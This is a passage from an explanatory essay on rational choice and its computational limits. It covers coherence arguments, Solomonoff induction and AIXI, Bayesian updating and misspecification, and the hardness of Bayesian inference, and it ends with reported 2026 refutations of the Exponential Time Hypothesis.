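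On the practical side, they rely on the philosopher Adam Bales (not the Bales who defended act-utilitarianism), who argued in 2023 that the drawbacks of behaving like a maximiser can be considerable and the benefits limited. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Perfect coherence doesn't protect against fraud, threats or a trader who knows more about the stock market, and effort spent removing cycles from one's preferences can't be spent learning about the market. Agents can also survive being somewhat exploitable. Firms still let their boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank three projects X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, majorities favour X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

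These considerations are compatible with a more modest claim, that pressure to perform well pushes agents towards coherence, especially where incoherence would harm them most. For example, a firm that trades the same three assets every day will probably notice if it keeps paying for trades that leave it with the asset it started with. This claim seems right, and it implies that how coherent agents are depends on the task and must be determined empirically.

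### The triviality objection

We may learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it behaves as if maximising expected utility, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if the description of an outcome can include everything about how it came about. For example, the collector who paid £3 to get her own painting back is a perfect maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to making exactly those trades in that order and 0 to everything else. The cook whose preferences ran in a circle failed the test earlier only because we described the outcomes the same way each morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an "agent" that does nothing passes the test.

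The objection is awkward for defenders of the coherence arguments. If outcomes are described finely enough, no agent is incoherent, so no money pump can show that anyone has made a mistake. Some agents are incoherent under coarser descriptions, but they can reply that the description omits something they care about, much as Savage replaced the bathing suit with the swim.

The best reply is to fix in advance what the utility may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell listed in LessWrong's index of the debate, *Coherence Arguments*, does this by letting utility depend only on the final state. For example, a robot might end each day in one of three rooms. Given a choice between rooms 1 and 2, it goes to room 1; between 2 and 3, it goes to 2; and between 3 and 1, it goes to 3. If only the final room matters, room 1 must be worth at least as much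 as room 2, room 2 at least as much as room 3, and room 3 at least as much as room 1. All three must therefore be worth the same, so the robot's behaviour maximises only a utility function that values every room equally. Under most simple descriptions of what the robot is for, this behaviour would be a failure.

The triviality objection shows that a prediction or criticism based on the theorems needs a separate premise about what the agent cares about, but it does not make the theorems empty. The premise is easy to supply for a delivery robot, because its designers chose the destination, but it is often disputed when the agent is a person.

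## Solomonoff induction and AIXI as ideals that cannot be computed

The axioms require an agent's probabilities to be consistent but allow almost any prior. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with expected utility maximisation in 2000 to define an ideal agent, AIXI. People who think there is only one right way to reason and decide often cite Solomonoff's prior and AIXI. There are theorems about how well both perform, but no computer can run either of them.

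### A prior over programs

Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs. They run on a universal machine, which can simulate any other computer, and each prints a sequence of 0s and 1s. A program *l* bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ, the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

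Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by discarding every program whose output conflicts with the data so far and taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If M(*x*) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string *x*, the probability that a 1 comes next is M(*x*1) / M(*x*). A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with four is enough to show the method.

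| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 16/64 | 111111… |
| B | 3 bits | 8/64 | 101010… |
| C | 5 bits | 2/64 | 110110… |
| D | 6 bits | 1/64 | 111100… |

Suppose program C generates the data. All four programs output 1 as the first bit. A, C and D also output 1 as the second bit, and together they have 19 of the 27 units of weight, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 70 per cent. The second bit is 1, which eliminates B. Only C outputs 0 as the third bit, and it has just 2 of the remaining 19 units, so the predictor incorrectly predicts another 1. The 0 eliminates A and D, leaving only C, so all later predictions are correct.

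Whenever the predictor chooses the side with more weight and is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight drops out. The total starts at 1 or less, and the program that generates the data always keeps its weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is its length in bits, so the predictor can make at most *l* mistakes. For C the limit is 5, and the predictor made only 1. The shortest program that prints the sequence gives the lowest limit, and its length is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

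Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for sources that involve chance, provided that some program can compute their probabilities. It limits the squared difference between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true probability, summed over all time. The expected sum is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. If that program has 1,000 bits, the expected number of times the predictor is off by at least 10 percentage points is below 35,000, however long the sequence runs.

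The bound holds only if the source is computable, and it is weak in the early stages if the shortest program is long. Changing the universal machine can also increase the number of mistakes, but by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a machine's shortest program for the sequence is at least *m* bits long, nothing guarantees fewer than *m* mistakes.

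### Why no computer can run it

No program can make Solomonoff's predictions. If one could, a second program could run it, find which bit it gives the higher probability, and print the opposite. The first program would then get every bit of this output wrong. But the second program has a finite length, so Solomonoff's predictions can be wrong about its output only a finite number of times. By the same argument, every predictor that a computer can run gets every bit of some computable sequence wrong, so no practical method can have Solomonoff's guarantee.

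The obstacle to computing these probabilities is the halting problem. Suppose the toy machine also has a 4-bit program E, with a weight of 4/64, that prints 11 and then computes for a million steps without printing anything more. After 11, the probability of another 1 is 21/23 if E eventually prints a 1, but 17/23 if it prints a 0 or nothing. No algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it will eventually print a 1. A computer can run all the programs, giving each a little more time in turn, and add up the weights of those whose output matches the data. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it the total still is.

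If E never prints again, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to only 19/23. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no algorithm can filter out the programs that will stop printing, so the mixture has to include them. This shortfall can change which action is best, as an example below shows.

### AIXI's choice rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r* between 0 and 1. The hypotheses are again programs weighted by 2⁻ˡ, but each one now reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Let *h* be the history so far and ξ(*e* | *ha*) the probability of percept *e* after action *a*, according to the weighted vote. If the agent's life ends after step *m*, the value of a history is

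V(*h*) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(*e* | *ha*) × [*r* + V(*hae*)],

where V is 0 after step *m*. AIXI takes the action that gives this maximum.

For each action, AIXI considers every percept that could follow. It adds each percept's reward to the most reward it could expect afterwards, multiplies that sum by the percept's probability, and adds up the results. It then compares the actions by their totals. The calculation works backwards from the last step, as Simon's house seller does, but it covers every possible future in every computable world.

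By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on this measure. Hutter called AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" in his original abstract, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces.

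Hutter also proved that AIXI's forecasts of its own future rewards converge to the true values in any computable environment, but this holds only for the actions AIXI takes. Suppose a left-hand lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Programs with 80 per cent of the weight predict that touching the right-hand lever ends all rewards forever, and the rest predict that it gives 1 every time. Pulling the right-hand lever has an expected reward of 0.2 per step, so AIXI pulls the left one. Both groups of programs predicted the 0.5 it receives, so their weights do not change. AIXI will therefore pull the left-hand lever forever, even if the right-hand one would have given twice the reward.

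The main difference between prediction and action is that an agent's choices determine which data it gets. A predictor gets the same data whatever it guesses, so a poor prior does it limited damage.

### Bad universal machines

Leike and Hutter generalised this weakness in a theorem. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and a small threshold, say 0.01, they construct a universal machine with what they call a dogmatic prior, which favours one world by 100 to 1. That world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, departing is then worth less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward under the ordinary prior exceeds 0.01. Nothing AIXI observes changes the odds, because the punishing world looks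 normal until the agent departs from the policy.

In a task that pays 1 for every correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows this policy and earns less than the average of 1/2 it would get by tossing a coin. This can go on for ever, but AIXI abandons the policy if the reward it expects from it falls below the threshold. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment can't deter it.

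Leike and Hutter accept that such a machine is an unnatural choice, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require the chosen machine and a standard reference machine to have short programs for simulating each other, but this would exclude little. With a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one, and if the policy is simple, the program for the reverse simulation is also fairly short. Someone would also have to choose the reference machine.

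Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure has the same problem. An AIXI agent built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure based on another, and for some machines an agent that does nothing gets a nearly perfect score. The upper bound in *From AGI to ASI* is therefore correct only when the agent and the measure use the same prior.

Pareto optimality is a standard that does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, meaning that no other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Environments here take the place of Wald's states. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too. Suppose that a rival dominates policy π. The two must at some point choose differently after the same history. Some program reproduces that history and then gives a reward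 of 1 forever to an agent that chooses as π does, and 0 to any other. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it cannot dominate π. Domination eliminated four of the nine rules in Wald's analysis of the egg, but it eliminates no policies when all computable environments are included.

Better results hold for narrower classes of environments. Hutter proved that if some policy can learn to behave optimally in every environment of a class, a Bayesian agent with a prior over that class can too. Such a policy exists for a class of certain environments in which no mistake is permanent. None exists for the class of all computable environments, because going left on the first step is fatal in some of them and going right is fatal in others.

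### When utilities have no upper limit

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that if a similar agent's utilities can be arbitrarily large, its expected utilities are undefined or infinite.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and some algorithm can calculate a lower limit on that probability from the environment's program. Solomonoff-style weights satisfy this. Second, the utility depends on the agent's sequence of perceptions, and an algorithm can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any given number. De Blanc questioned defining utility over perceptions, since people care about their families and not just how their families appear to them.

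The proof relies on short programs being able to specify very large numbers. A 100-bit program has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰ but can specify a number such as 10¹⁰⁰⁰. As programs get longer, the largest utility they can specify grows faster than any computable function, while their probability stays above a computable lower bound. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum has no finite value. These environments do not depend on what the agent does, so the same problem arises under every policy and the agent cannot rank policies.

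This is a gap in expected utility as a standard of evaluation, and even an infinitely fast computer could not find a maximum that does not exist. Requiring utilities to be bounded avoids the problem, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's postulates imply bounded utilities. But a person who thinks that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good cannot accept this solution.

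### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each of them at most *t* steps per decision. Before it starts, it searches for programs that it can prove never overestimate their own future reward. At each decision it runs all of these programs and takes the action given by the one with the highest estimate. Measured by these provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the limits *t* and *l*.

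AIXItl needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps for every decision. Setting *l* to 100 bits allows programs about as long as a 12-letter word. Even if each ran for only one step, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years per decision. With 1,000 bits, the number of steps has more than 300 digits. AIXItl also uses far more time than the agents it outperforms, so the theorem does not show that it is the best program for any given machine, which bounded optimality would require.

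Joel Veness, Hutter and three co-authors took a more practical approach in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), replacing the set of all programs with models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The number of models grows extremely fast with the length of this memory of recent bits, but a method called context tree weighting computes their exact weighted average in time proportional to the memory's length. The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of adding up all of them.

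Without being given the rules, this single program learned several small mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. It came close to the best possible score in most of these. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned sensible habits such as avoiding ghosts, but still played well below the best possible level. The experiments show that the ideal can lead to a working design. They also show that this design worked because it was restricted to a special family of models, a restriction the ideal lacks. The fast averaging is possible only for this family.

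### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to contain the player. A real machine is part of its environment, which can damage or alter the hardware it runs on. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

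The most direct repair is to let the programs predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this predictor can fail even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause it, and they do not know whether the agent would produce one. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 prevents the failure in all deterministic environments.

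Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach based on reflective oracles. These hypothetical devices answer questions about what programs will print, including programs that consult the oracle, and sometimes answer at random to avoid contradictions. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. An algorithm can produce guesses about the oracle's answers that eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. The approach still assumes that the agent has unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

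*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about entire universes, including their own behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that counts only what its choice causes will defect. The paper's agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it can prefer to cooperate. Both kinds of agent maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities, so the rule does not determine which action to choose until someone specifies the probabilities.

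Meulemans and colleagues also found that bad universal machines remain a problem. An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best response to its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. This disproved a conjecture by Elliot Catt and co-authors that such failures occur only with exotic sets of hypotheses. Agents that plan further ahead as time passes do converge.

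*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that has no model of the world. It predicts only how much reward will follow each of its actions and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that the agent eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own rewards. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee this for small margins. For a margin of 0.1, the proof allows at most one random action in a thousand if each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before.

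The random actions fix the problem with the levers, because the agent will eventually try the right-hand one. But if that lever ends all payments, the agent will lose them by trying it. The theorem compares the agent only with the best possible performance from its current position, so an agent that has ruined its prospects still counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter had raised the same objection to an earlier agent that explores. Kim and Lee also give no limit on how long the learning takes, and they rely on reflective oracles to show that suitable hypotheses exist.

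Programs that stop producing output also make it unclear what the agent should value. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If the end of the history means death, with a value of 0, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. But the history might end only because a hypothesis makes no further predictions. An agent that assumes it would receive the lowest reward in this world, which is 1, from then on values the risky policy at 4/3 and prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the end of the output usually means death, nor do they think that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst.

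### Can an unreachable ideal guide real agents?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that these ideals tell us little about real reasoning. Ngo is criticising the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality for all agents, not the use of Bayesian statistics. Ngo imagines a giant lookup table that contains the best action for every sequence of inputs up to a million years long. It would behave perfectly for all that time, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking, because it only looks up answers. Similarly, a Solomonoff predictor may agree with a good reasoner in the limit, but it gets its answers in a different way, by simulating every possible universe.

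Ngo adds that "be more like the ideal" is poor advice. An ideal Bayesian has already taken all its old evidence into account, considers every sceptical hypothesis, and gains nothing from making predictions before the data arrive. A person who imitated any of these traits would reason worse. Defenders of the ideal use common sense to choose which features to imitate, and Ngo thinks that the useful ones, such as thinking in probabilities and starting from base rates, can be justified without appeal to the ideal.

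One commenter on the same page compares Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that Yudkowsky also used as an example of a law. Thermodynamic equations alone will not make a car's engine more efficient, but a good engine designer knows them. Another commenter points out that Ngo's argument would also rule out much of science. Engineers use linear approximations that are exact only for infinitely small changes, and physicists apply thermodynamics to finite numbers of particles.

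A third commenter describes a large company's spelling checker. Part of the program multiplied a prior by the strength of the evidence, but nobody there knew this any more, and colleagues had fitted two exponents in the formula separately. The commenter recognised the calculation, saw no reason for the exponents to differ, and discovered that the test data overlapped with the training data. Correcting this improved the program. This is one person's account, and it supports Bayes' rule as a tool for finding errors more than it supports Solomonoff's prior.

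Limits can also be misleading. The matrix multiplication algorithms that are fastest in theory are useless in practice, because they beat ordinary methods only on matrices far too large to store. AIXItl is an even more extreme case. One participant in the discussion concludes that it is surprising when limits work well, and that we should check each new use in practice. This seems right, and the comparison with heat engines shows that we should check how far a real system falls short of its limit. An engineer can calculate the Carnot limit for a particular engine. Between 600 and 300 kelvin it is 50 per cent, so an engine that achieves 35 per cent can gain at most 15 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the equivalent limit for a real predictor, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. We can only find an upper bound on the ideal predictor's mistakes, since a short program that generates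 the data shows that Solomonoff's predictor would have made few mistakes on them.

The ideal also omits the task of inventing hypotheses, which takes up much of real reasoning. A Solomonoff predictor starts with every computable hypothesis, so it never has to invent one. A scientist who considers only straight lines for a set of points will not discover a parabola by updating the probabilities of the lines, because Bayes' rule does not generate new hypotheses.

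Taken together, the theorems support these conclusions:

- An agent with bounded rewards and a definite prior over computable worlds has a best policy by its own standards, even though no machine can find it.
- If a program of moderate length generates the data, favouring short programs is a good way to predict them.
- It is reasonable for a designer to start from the ideal, restrict the hypotheses until the calculation is feasible, and test the result.

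They do not support these:

- A prior is unbiased because it comes from a universal machine.
- A machine whose design resembles AIXI more closely will perform better.
- An agent with limited computing power should choose by calculating expected utilities.

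## Bayesian updating: when it is optimal and what it costs to compute

Solomonoff's predictor applies Bayesian updating to every possible program. Most people who use the rule consider only a few hypotheses. Many philosophers think everyone should use it to revise their beliefs. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, lists two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. The second, conditionalization, is that after learning A, an agent's new probability for B should equal its old probability for B given A.

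### One update

The cook who sniffs the sixth egg can serve as an example again. Of 1,000 such eggs, 100 are rotten, and 80 of those smell. Another 900 are good, but 90 of those seem to smell. That makes 170 eggs with a smell, of which 80 are rotten, so a smell should raise the cook's probability of rot from 10 per cent to 80/170, or 47 per cent. Only 20 of the 830 eggs without a smell are rotten, so no smell should lower it to 2.4 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the first figure as

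P(rotten | smell) = P(smell | rotten) × P(rotten) / P(smell) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.17.

The saucer is still the best act at 47 per cent, but the bowl is best at 2.4 per cent. A cook who sniffs, updates and then maximises expected utility averages 95.95, compared with 93.5 for one who uses the saucer without sniffing.

### Why this rule and not another

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. An agent that has the information can still do whatever it would have done without it, but can also switch if the information favours another action. For the cook, sniffing first raises expected utility by 2.45 units.

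Good's theorem assumes that looking and thinking do not lower utility. If sniffing and working out the posterior lower the cook's utility by more than 2.45 units, the cook should skip both. The theorem also assumes that the agent will process the information correctly. Suppose the cook ignores the base rate of 10 per cent rotten eggs and updates as if half were rotten. The cook then thinks an egg that smells is 89 per cent likely to be rotten and bins it, but thinks an egg with no smell is 18 per cent likely to be rotten and puts it into the saucer. This cook averages 92.55 units, less than a cook who never sniffs. The economist David Grether found this mistake in experiments in 1980, especially among subjects with little experience or weak incentives.

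In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defended Bayesian updating on grounds of accuracy. If the cook keeps the probability of rot at 10 per cent whatever the egg smells like, the expected error is 0.090, calculated from the cook's own prior with the squared measure used for the weather forecaster. Updating by Bayes' rule reduces it to 0.062, the lowest possible for any way of responding to the smell. Ignoring the base rate raises it to 0.112.

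The third argument, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973, extends the Dutch book over time. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the cook will ignore the base rate. Before the cook sniffs the egg, the bookmaker buys from him a bet that pays £10 if the egg is rotten and is called off if it doesn't smell. The cook's fair price is £4.71. If the egg smells, the cook now values the bet at £8.89 and buys it back at that price, losing £4.18 whether or not the egg is rotten. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also sells the cook, in advance, a bet that pays £4.18 if the egg smells, at its fair price of 71p. If the egg smells, this payout cancels the £4.18 loss, so the cook ends up down 71p whether or not it smells.

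A bounded agent breaks several premises of these arguments:

- The agent must know beforehand everything it might learn, so that it has a plan for each case. Binmore's Alice, who crosses some bridges only when she comes to them, has no such plan. The bookmaker cannot exploit a plan that doesn't exist, and Greaves and Wallace's comparison of plans does not cover her.
- The agent must remember what it has learned. Someone who forgets the smell but keeps the 47 per cent may count the same evidence again on the next sniff.
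- The agent must have all its conditional probabilities available at no cost. The rule needs only one multiplication and one division for the egg, but far more in larger problems.

All three arguments also rely on the agent's own prior to assess the updating rule. They show that someone who trusts that prior should plan to update from it, but this doesn't help if the prior excludes the true hypothesis.

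### Growing certain of something false

Suppose the cook buys eggs from a new supplier and considers only two hypotheses, that 10 per cent of the eggs are rotten and that 90 per cent are, and gives them equal probability. The true share is 55 per cent. Each rotten egg multiplies the odds in favour of "90 per cent" by nine, and each good egg divides them by nine. After 100 eggs, 55 of them rotten, the odds in favour of "90 per cent" are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one, even though that hypothesis is false.

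This error lowers the cook's average payoff by 4 units per egg from then on. Before seeing any eggs, the cook thought an egg was as likely to be rotten as not and used the saucer, which averages 86.75 units when 55 per cent of eggs are rotten. Now the cook throws every egg away unopened, which averages 82.75. The loss occurs even though the information was free and the cook processed it exactly as Bayes' rule requires. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees a gain only in the cook's own expectation.

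Statisticians call this misspecification. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on whichever available hypotheses come closest to the truth, by a measure based on how well they predict the data. If two are equally close, it may never settle on either. For example, if exactly half the eggs were rotten, the numbers of good and rotten eggs among the first 10,000 would typically differ by about 80. The odds would then be around 9⁸⁰ to 1 in favour of one hypothesis, and much later they could be just as extreme in favour of the other.

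If 90 per cent of the eggs were rotten, 100 eggs would almost never include as few as 55 rotten ones, so the result is a clear sign that this hypothesis is wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the cook has to make this check separately and then think of a better hypothesis. Solomonoff induction avoids the problem for computable sources by including every program, but any agent that can finish its calculations has to leave hypotheses out. In practice, it therefore matters how well the agent's method works when the true hypothesis is missing, and none of the three arguments for updating covers that case.

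### Inference in Bayesian networks

Even with the right hypotheses, the calculation can take too long. A Bayesian network is a compact way to describe the probabilities of many variables, such as the 50 propositions of Schwarz's robot. It has a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and a table for each variable giving its probability for every combination of values of its direct causes. If no variable has more than three direct causes, the robot needs at most 400 numbers instead of more than 10¹⁵. Inference means finding the probability of one variable given the observed values of others.

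In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. His proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". The proof builds a network in which each variable in the formula is a fair coin toss. Each clause has a node that is true if the coins satisfy it, and a chain of further nodes ends in one that is true only if all the clauses are. The probability that this last node is true equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. For example, if there are three variables and two clauses that each rule out a different one of the eight assignments, the probability is 6/8. A fast method for telling whether this probability is above zero would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

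Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation can be NP-hard too. Even an answer guaranteed only to be within a factor of two must distinguish zero from a tiny positive number. Allowing an error of a few percentage points makes inference easy when nothing has been observed, because a computer can simulate the network many times and count. But an observation can be so improbable that the simulation almost never reproduces it. If just one assignment of sixty variables satisfies a formula, a simulation has to run about 10¹⁸ times, on average, before the formula comes out true. Simulating and counting would therefore take too long to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true.

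Exact inference is easy in networks of certain shapes. In a chain of sixty yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, the calculation carries two numbers from each variable to the next and takes a few hundred multiplications in total. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl and others extended this method to networks without loops, which are quick to solve if no variable has many direct causes. For other networks, the main measure of difficulty is treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and grows as the connections become more tangled. Standard methods take time roughly proportional to the number of variables times 2 to the power of the treewidth. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables with a treewidth of 10 needs a few million steps, but with a treewidth of 100 the same methods are far too slow to use.

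A designer can therefore often still update exactly by choosing a model with few connections. But the model is misspecified if the real world has the connections that the designer removed.

### Acting well without a table of likelihoods

Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that choosing a good action is in general no easier than computing a posterior, even when the decision itself is tiny. This matters for a bounded agent, which needs a good action more than it needs a posterior.

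Liu fixes the states, the prior, the actions and the utilities, and varies only the source of evidence. The agent receives a signal, which is a string of 0s and 1s, and a circuit that fully describes how the signal is produced from the true state and some random bits. It does not receive a table of how likely each signal is in each state. One of Liu's examples is an investor who understands how a firm's accounts, managers and auditors produce a disclosure, but has no list of the probability of each possible disclosure. A method is tractable if it always picks an action in time polynomial in the length of the circuit's description and the signal.

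Liu's first theorem is that, if P ≠ PP, a tractable method that always picks the best action exists if and only if one action is best in every state. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. PP contains NP, so P ≠ PP is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

The egg problem is one of the hard cases, because the bowl is best for a good egg and the bin for a rotten one. (Liu requires positive utilities, so the ruined omelet needs a value slightly above 0.) The cook should switch from the bowl to the saucer when the probability of rot passes about 1 in 17. An electronic egg tester could draw a random assignment and check whether it satisfies a given formula. The tester is built so that, when its red light comes on, the probability of rot is one percentage point above the switching point if the assignment satisfied the formula and one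 point below if it did not. The cook sees only the light, so the correct posterior is a weighted average of these two probabilities. It lies above the switching point exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula. A small adjustment rules out ties. A cook who always chose correctly between bowl and saucer would therefore be solving a PP-complete problem, even though there are only two states and two signals.

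Although this example depends on tiny differences in probability, Liu's second theorem shows that allowing imperfect decisions does not help if the agent must still do reasonably well after every signal. Always using the saucer yields 95 per cent of the best utility if the egg is good and 80/85, or 94.1 per cent, if it is rotten. The cook can therefore guarantee 94.1 per cent while ignoring every signal. If P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee more.

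The proof shows how a method that guarantees more than 94.1 per cent of the best utility could be used to quickly solve a formula with, say, sixty variables. It makes two copies of the formula, with the first variable set to true in one and false in the other. It then imagines a tester whose red light comes on if the egg is good and a random assignment satisfies the first copy, or if the egg is rotten and a random assignment satisfies the second. If only one copy can be satisfied, a red light reveals the state of the egg. Each of the cook's three acts yields no more than 94.1 per cent of the best utility in at least one state, so a cook using the method would not choose that act if the light had revealed that state. The copy corresponding to that state can therefore be safely discarded. Repeating this for each variable takes sixty decisions and leaves a single assignment, which satisfies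 the formula if any does.

Randomising raises the benchmark slightly. A cook who throws away about one egg in 24 at random and uses the saucer for the rest can guarantee 94.4 per cent on average without looking at the signal. Guaranteeing a higher average is again hard, under a similar assumption.

These percentages mean little by themselves because they depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1,000 to every utility would change none of the cook's preferences, but it would raise the guarantee from always using the saucer to 99.5 per cent. The result that no tractable method can guarantee more than a method that ignores the signal holds wherever the scale starts, as long as the utilities are positive.

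Liu also considers agents that only need to do well on average over the signals. Without a signal, the cook expects 93.5. Someone who always knew the state would expect 98.5, so ignoring the signal yields at least 94.9 per cent of what the best use of it could. No tractable method can guarantee more for every circuit, assuming BPP ≠ SZK. This roughly means that no fast randomised algorithm can always tell whether two circuits produce nearly identical outputs or almost completely different ones. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but several cryptographic systems depend on it.

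This last difficulty disappears, at least for randomised methods, if the number of possible signals is small. The agent runs the circuit many times for each state, counts how often each signal appears, and picks the act with the highest expected utility according to those counts. Suppose the cook's tester has two signals and the cook wants a 99 per cent chance of a policy that achieves at least 99 per cent of the best average. By Liu's formula, the cook needs about 141,000 simulated runs per state, which a computer can do almost instantly. With a million possible signals, the cook needs about 21 billion. A signal of sixty arbitrary bits would require too many runs to be feasible. It is an open question whether a method without randomness can succeed when there are few signals.

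The hardness results count against expected utility as a standard that agents can always meet. They do not favour any rival procedure, because they apply to every method of choosing, including habits and rules of thumb. The method that works also maximises expected utility, using estimated probabilities. The theorems are about the worst case, and many real sources of evidence, such as an ordinary sniff, are easy to interpret. Liu suggests that the hard cases may matter most when somebody creates them deliberately, such as a firm that wants its disclosures to be difficult to interpret.

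### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness leaves open whether a problem needs 2ⁿ steps or far fewer, though still more than any polynomial. Computer scientists have addressed such questions using the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. A stronger version, SETH, is that no algorithm stays much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments as clauses get longer.

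Both are false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that one of its models had found, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation almost immediately afterwards, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text) in the process.

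Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n* / √log *n*, ignoring a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any *c* > 0 the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough. Both companies' algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which matters for Bayesian inference because the probability in Cooper's construction is that count divided by 2ⁿ.

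According to Majdoddin (2026) in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Anthropic's algorithm first turns the formula into a large network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. The count is a sum over all possible strings, with the condition that both nodes in each pair agree on their string. The algorithm rewrites these conditions as simpler terms that are added and subtracted, each of which takes little computation to evaluate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each repetition lowers the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of nodes needed.

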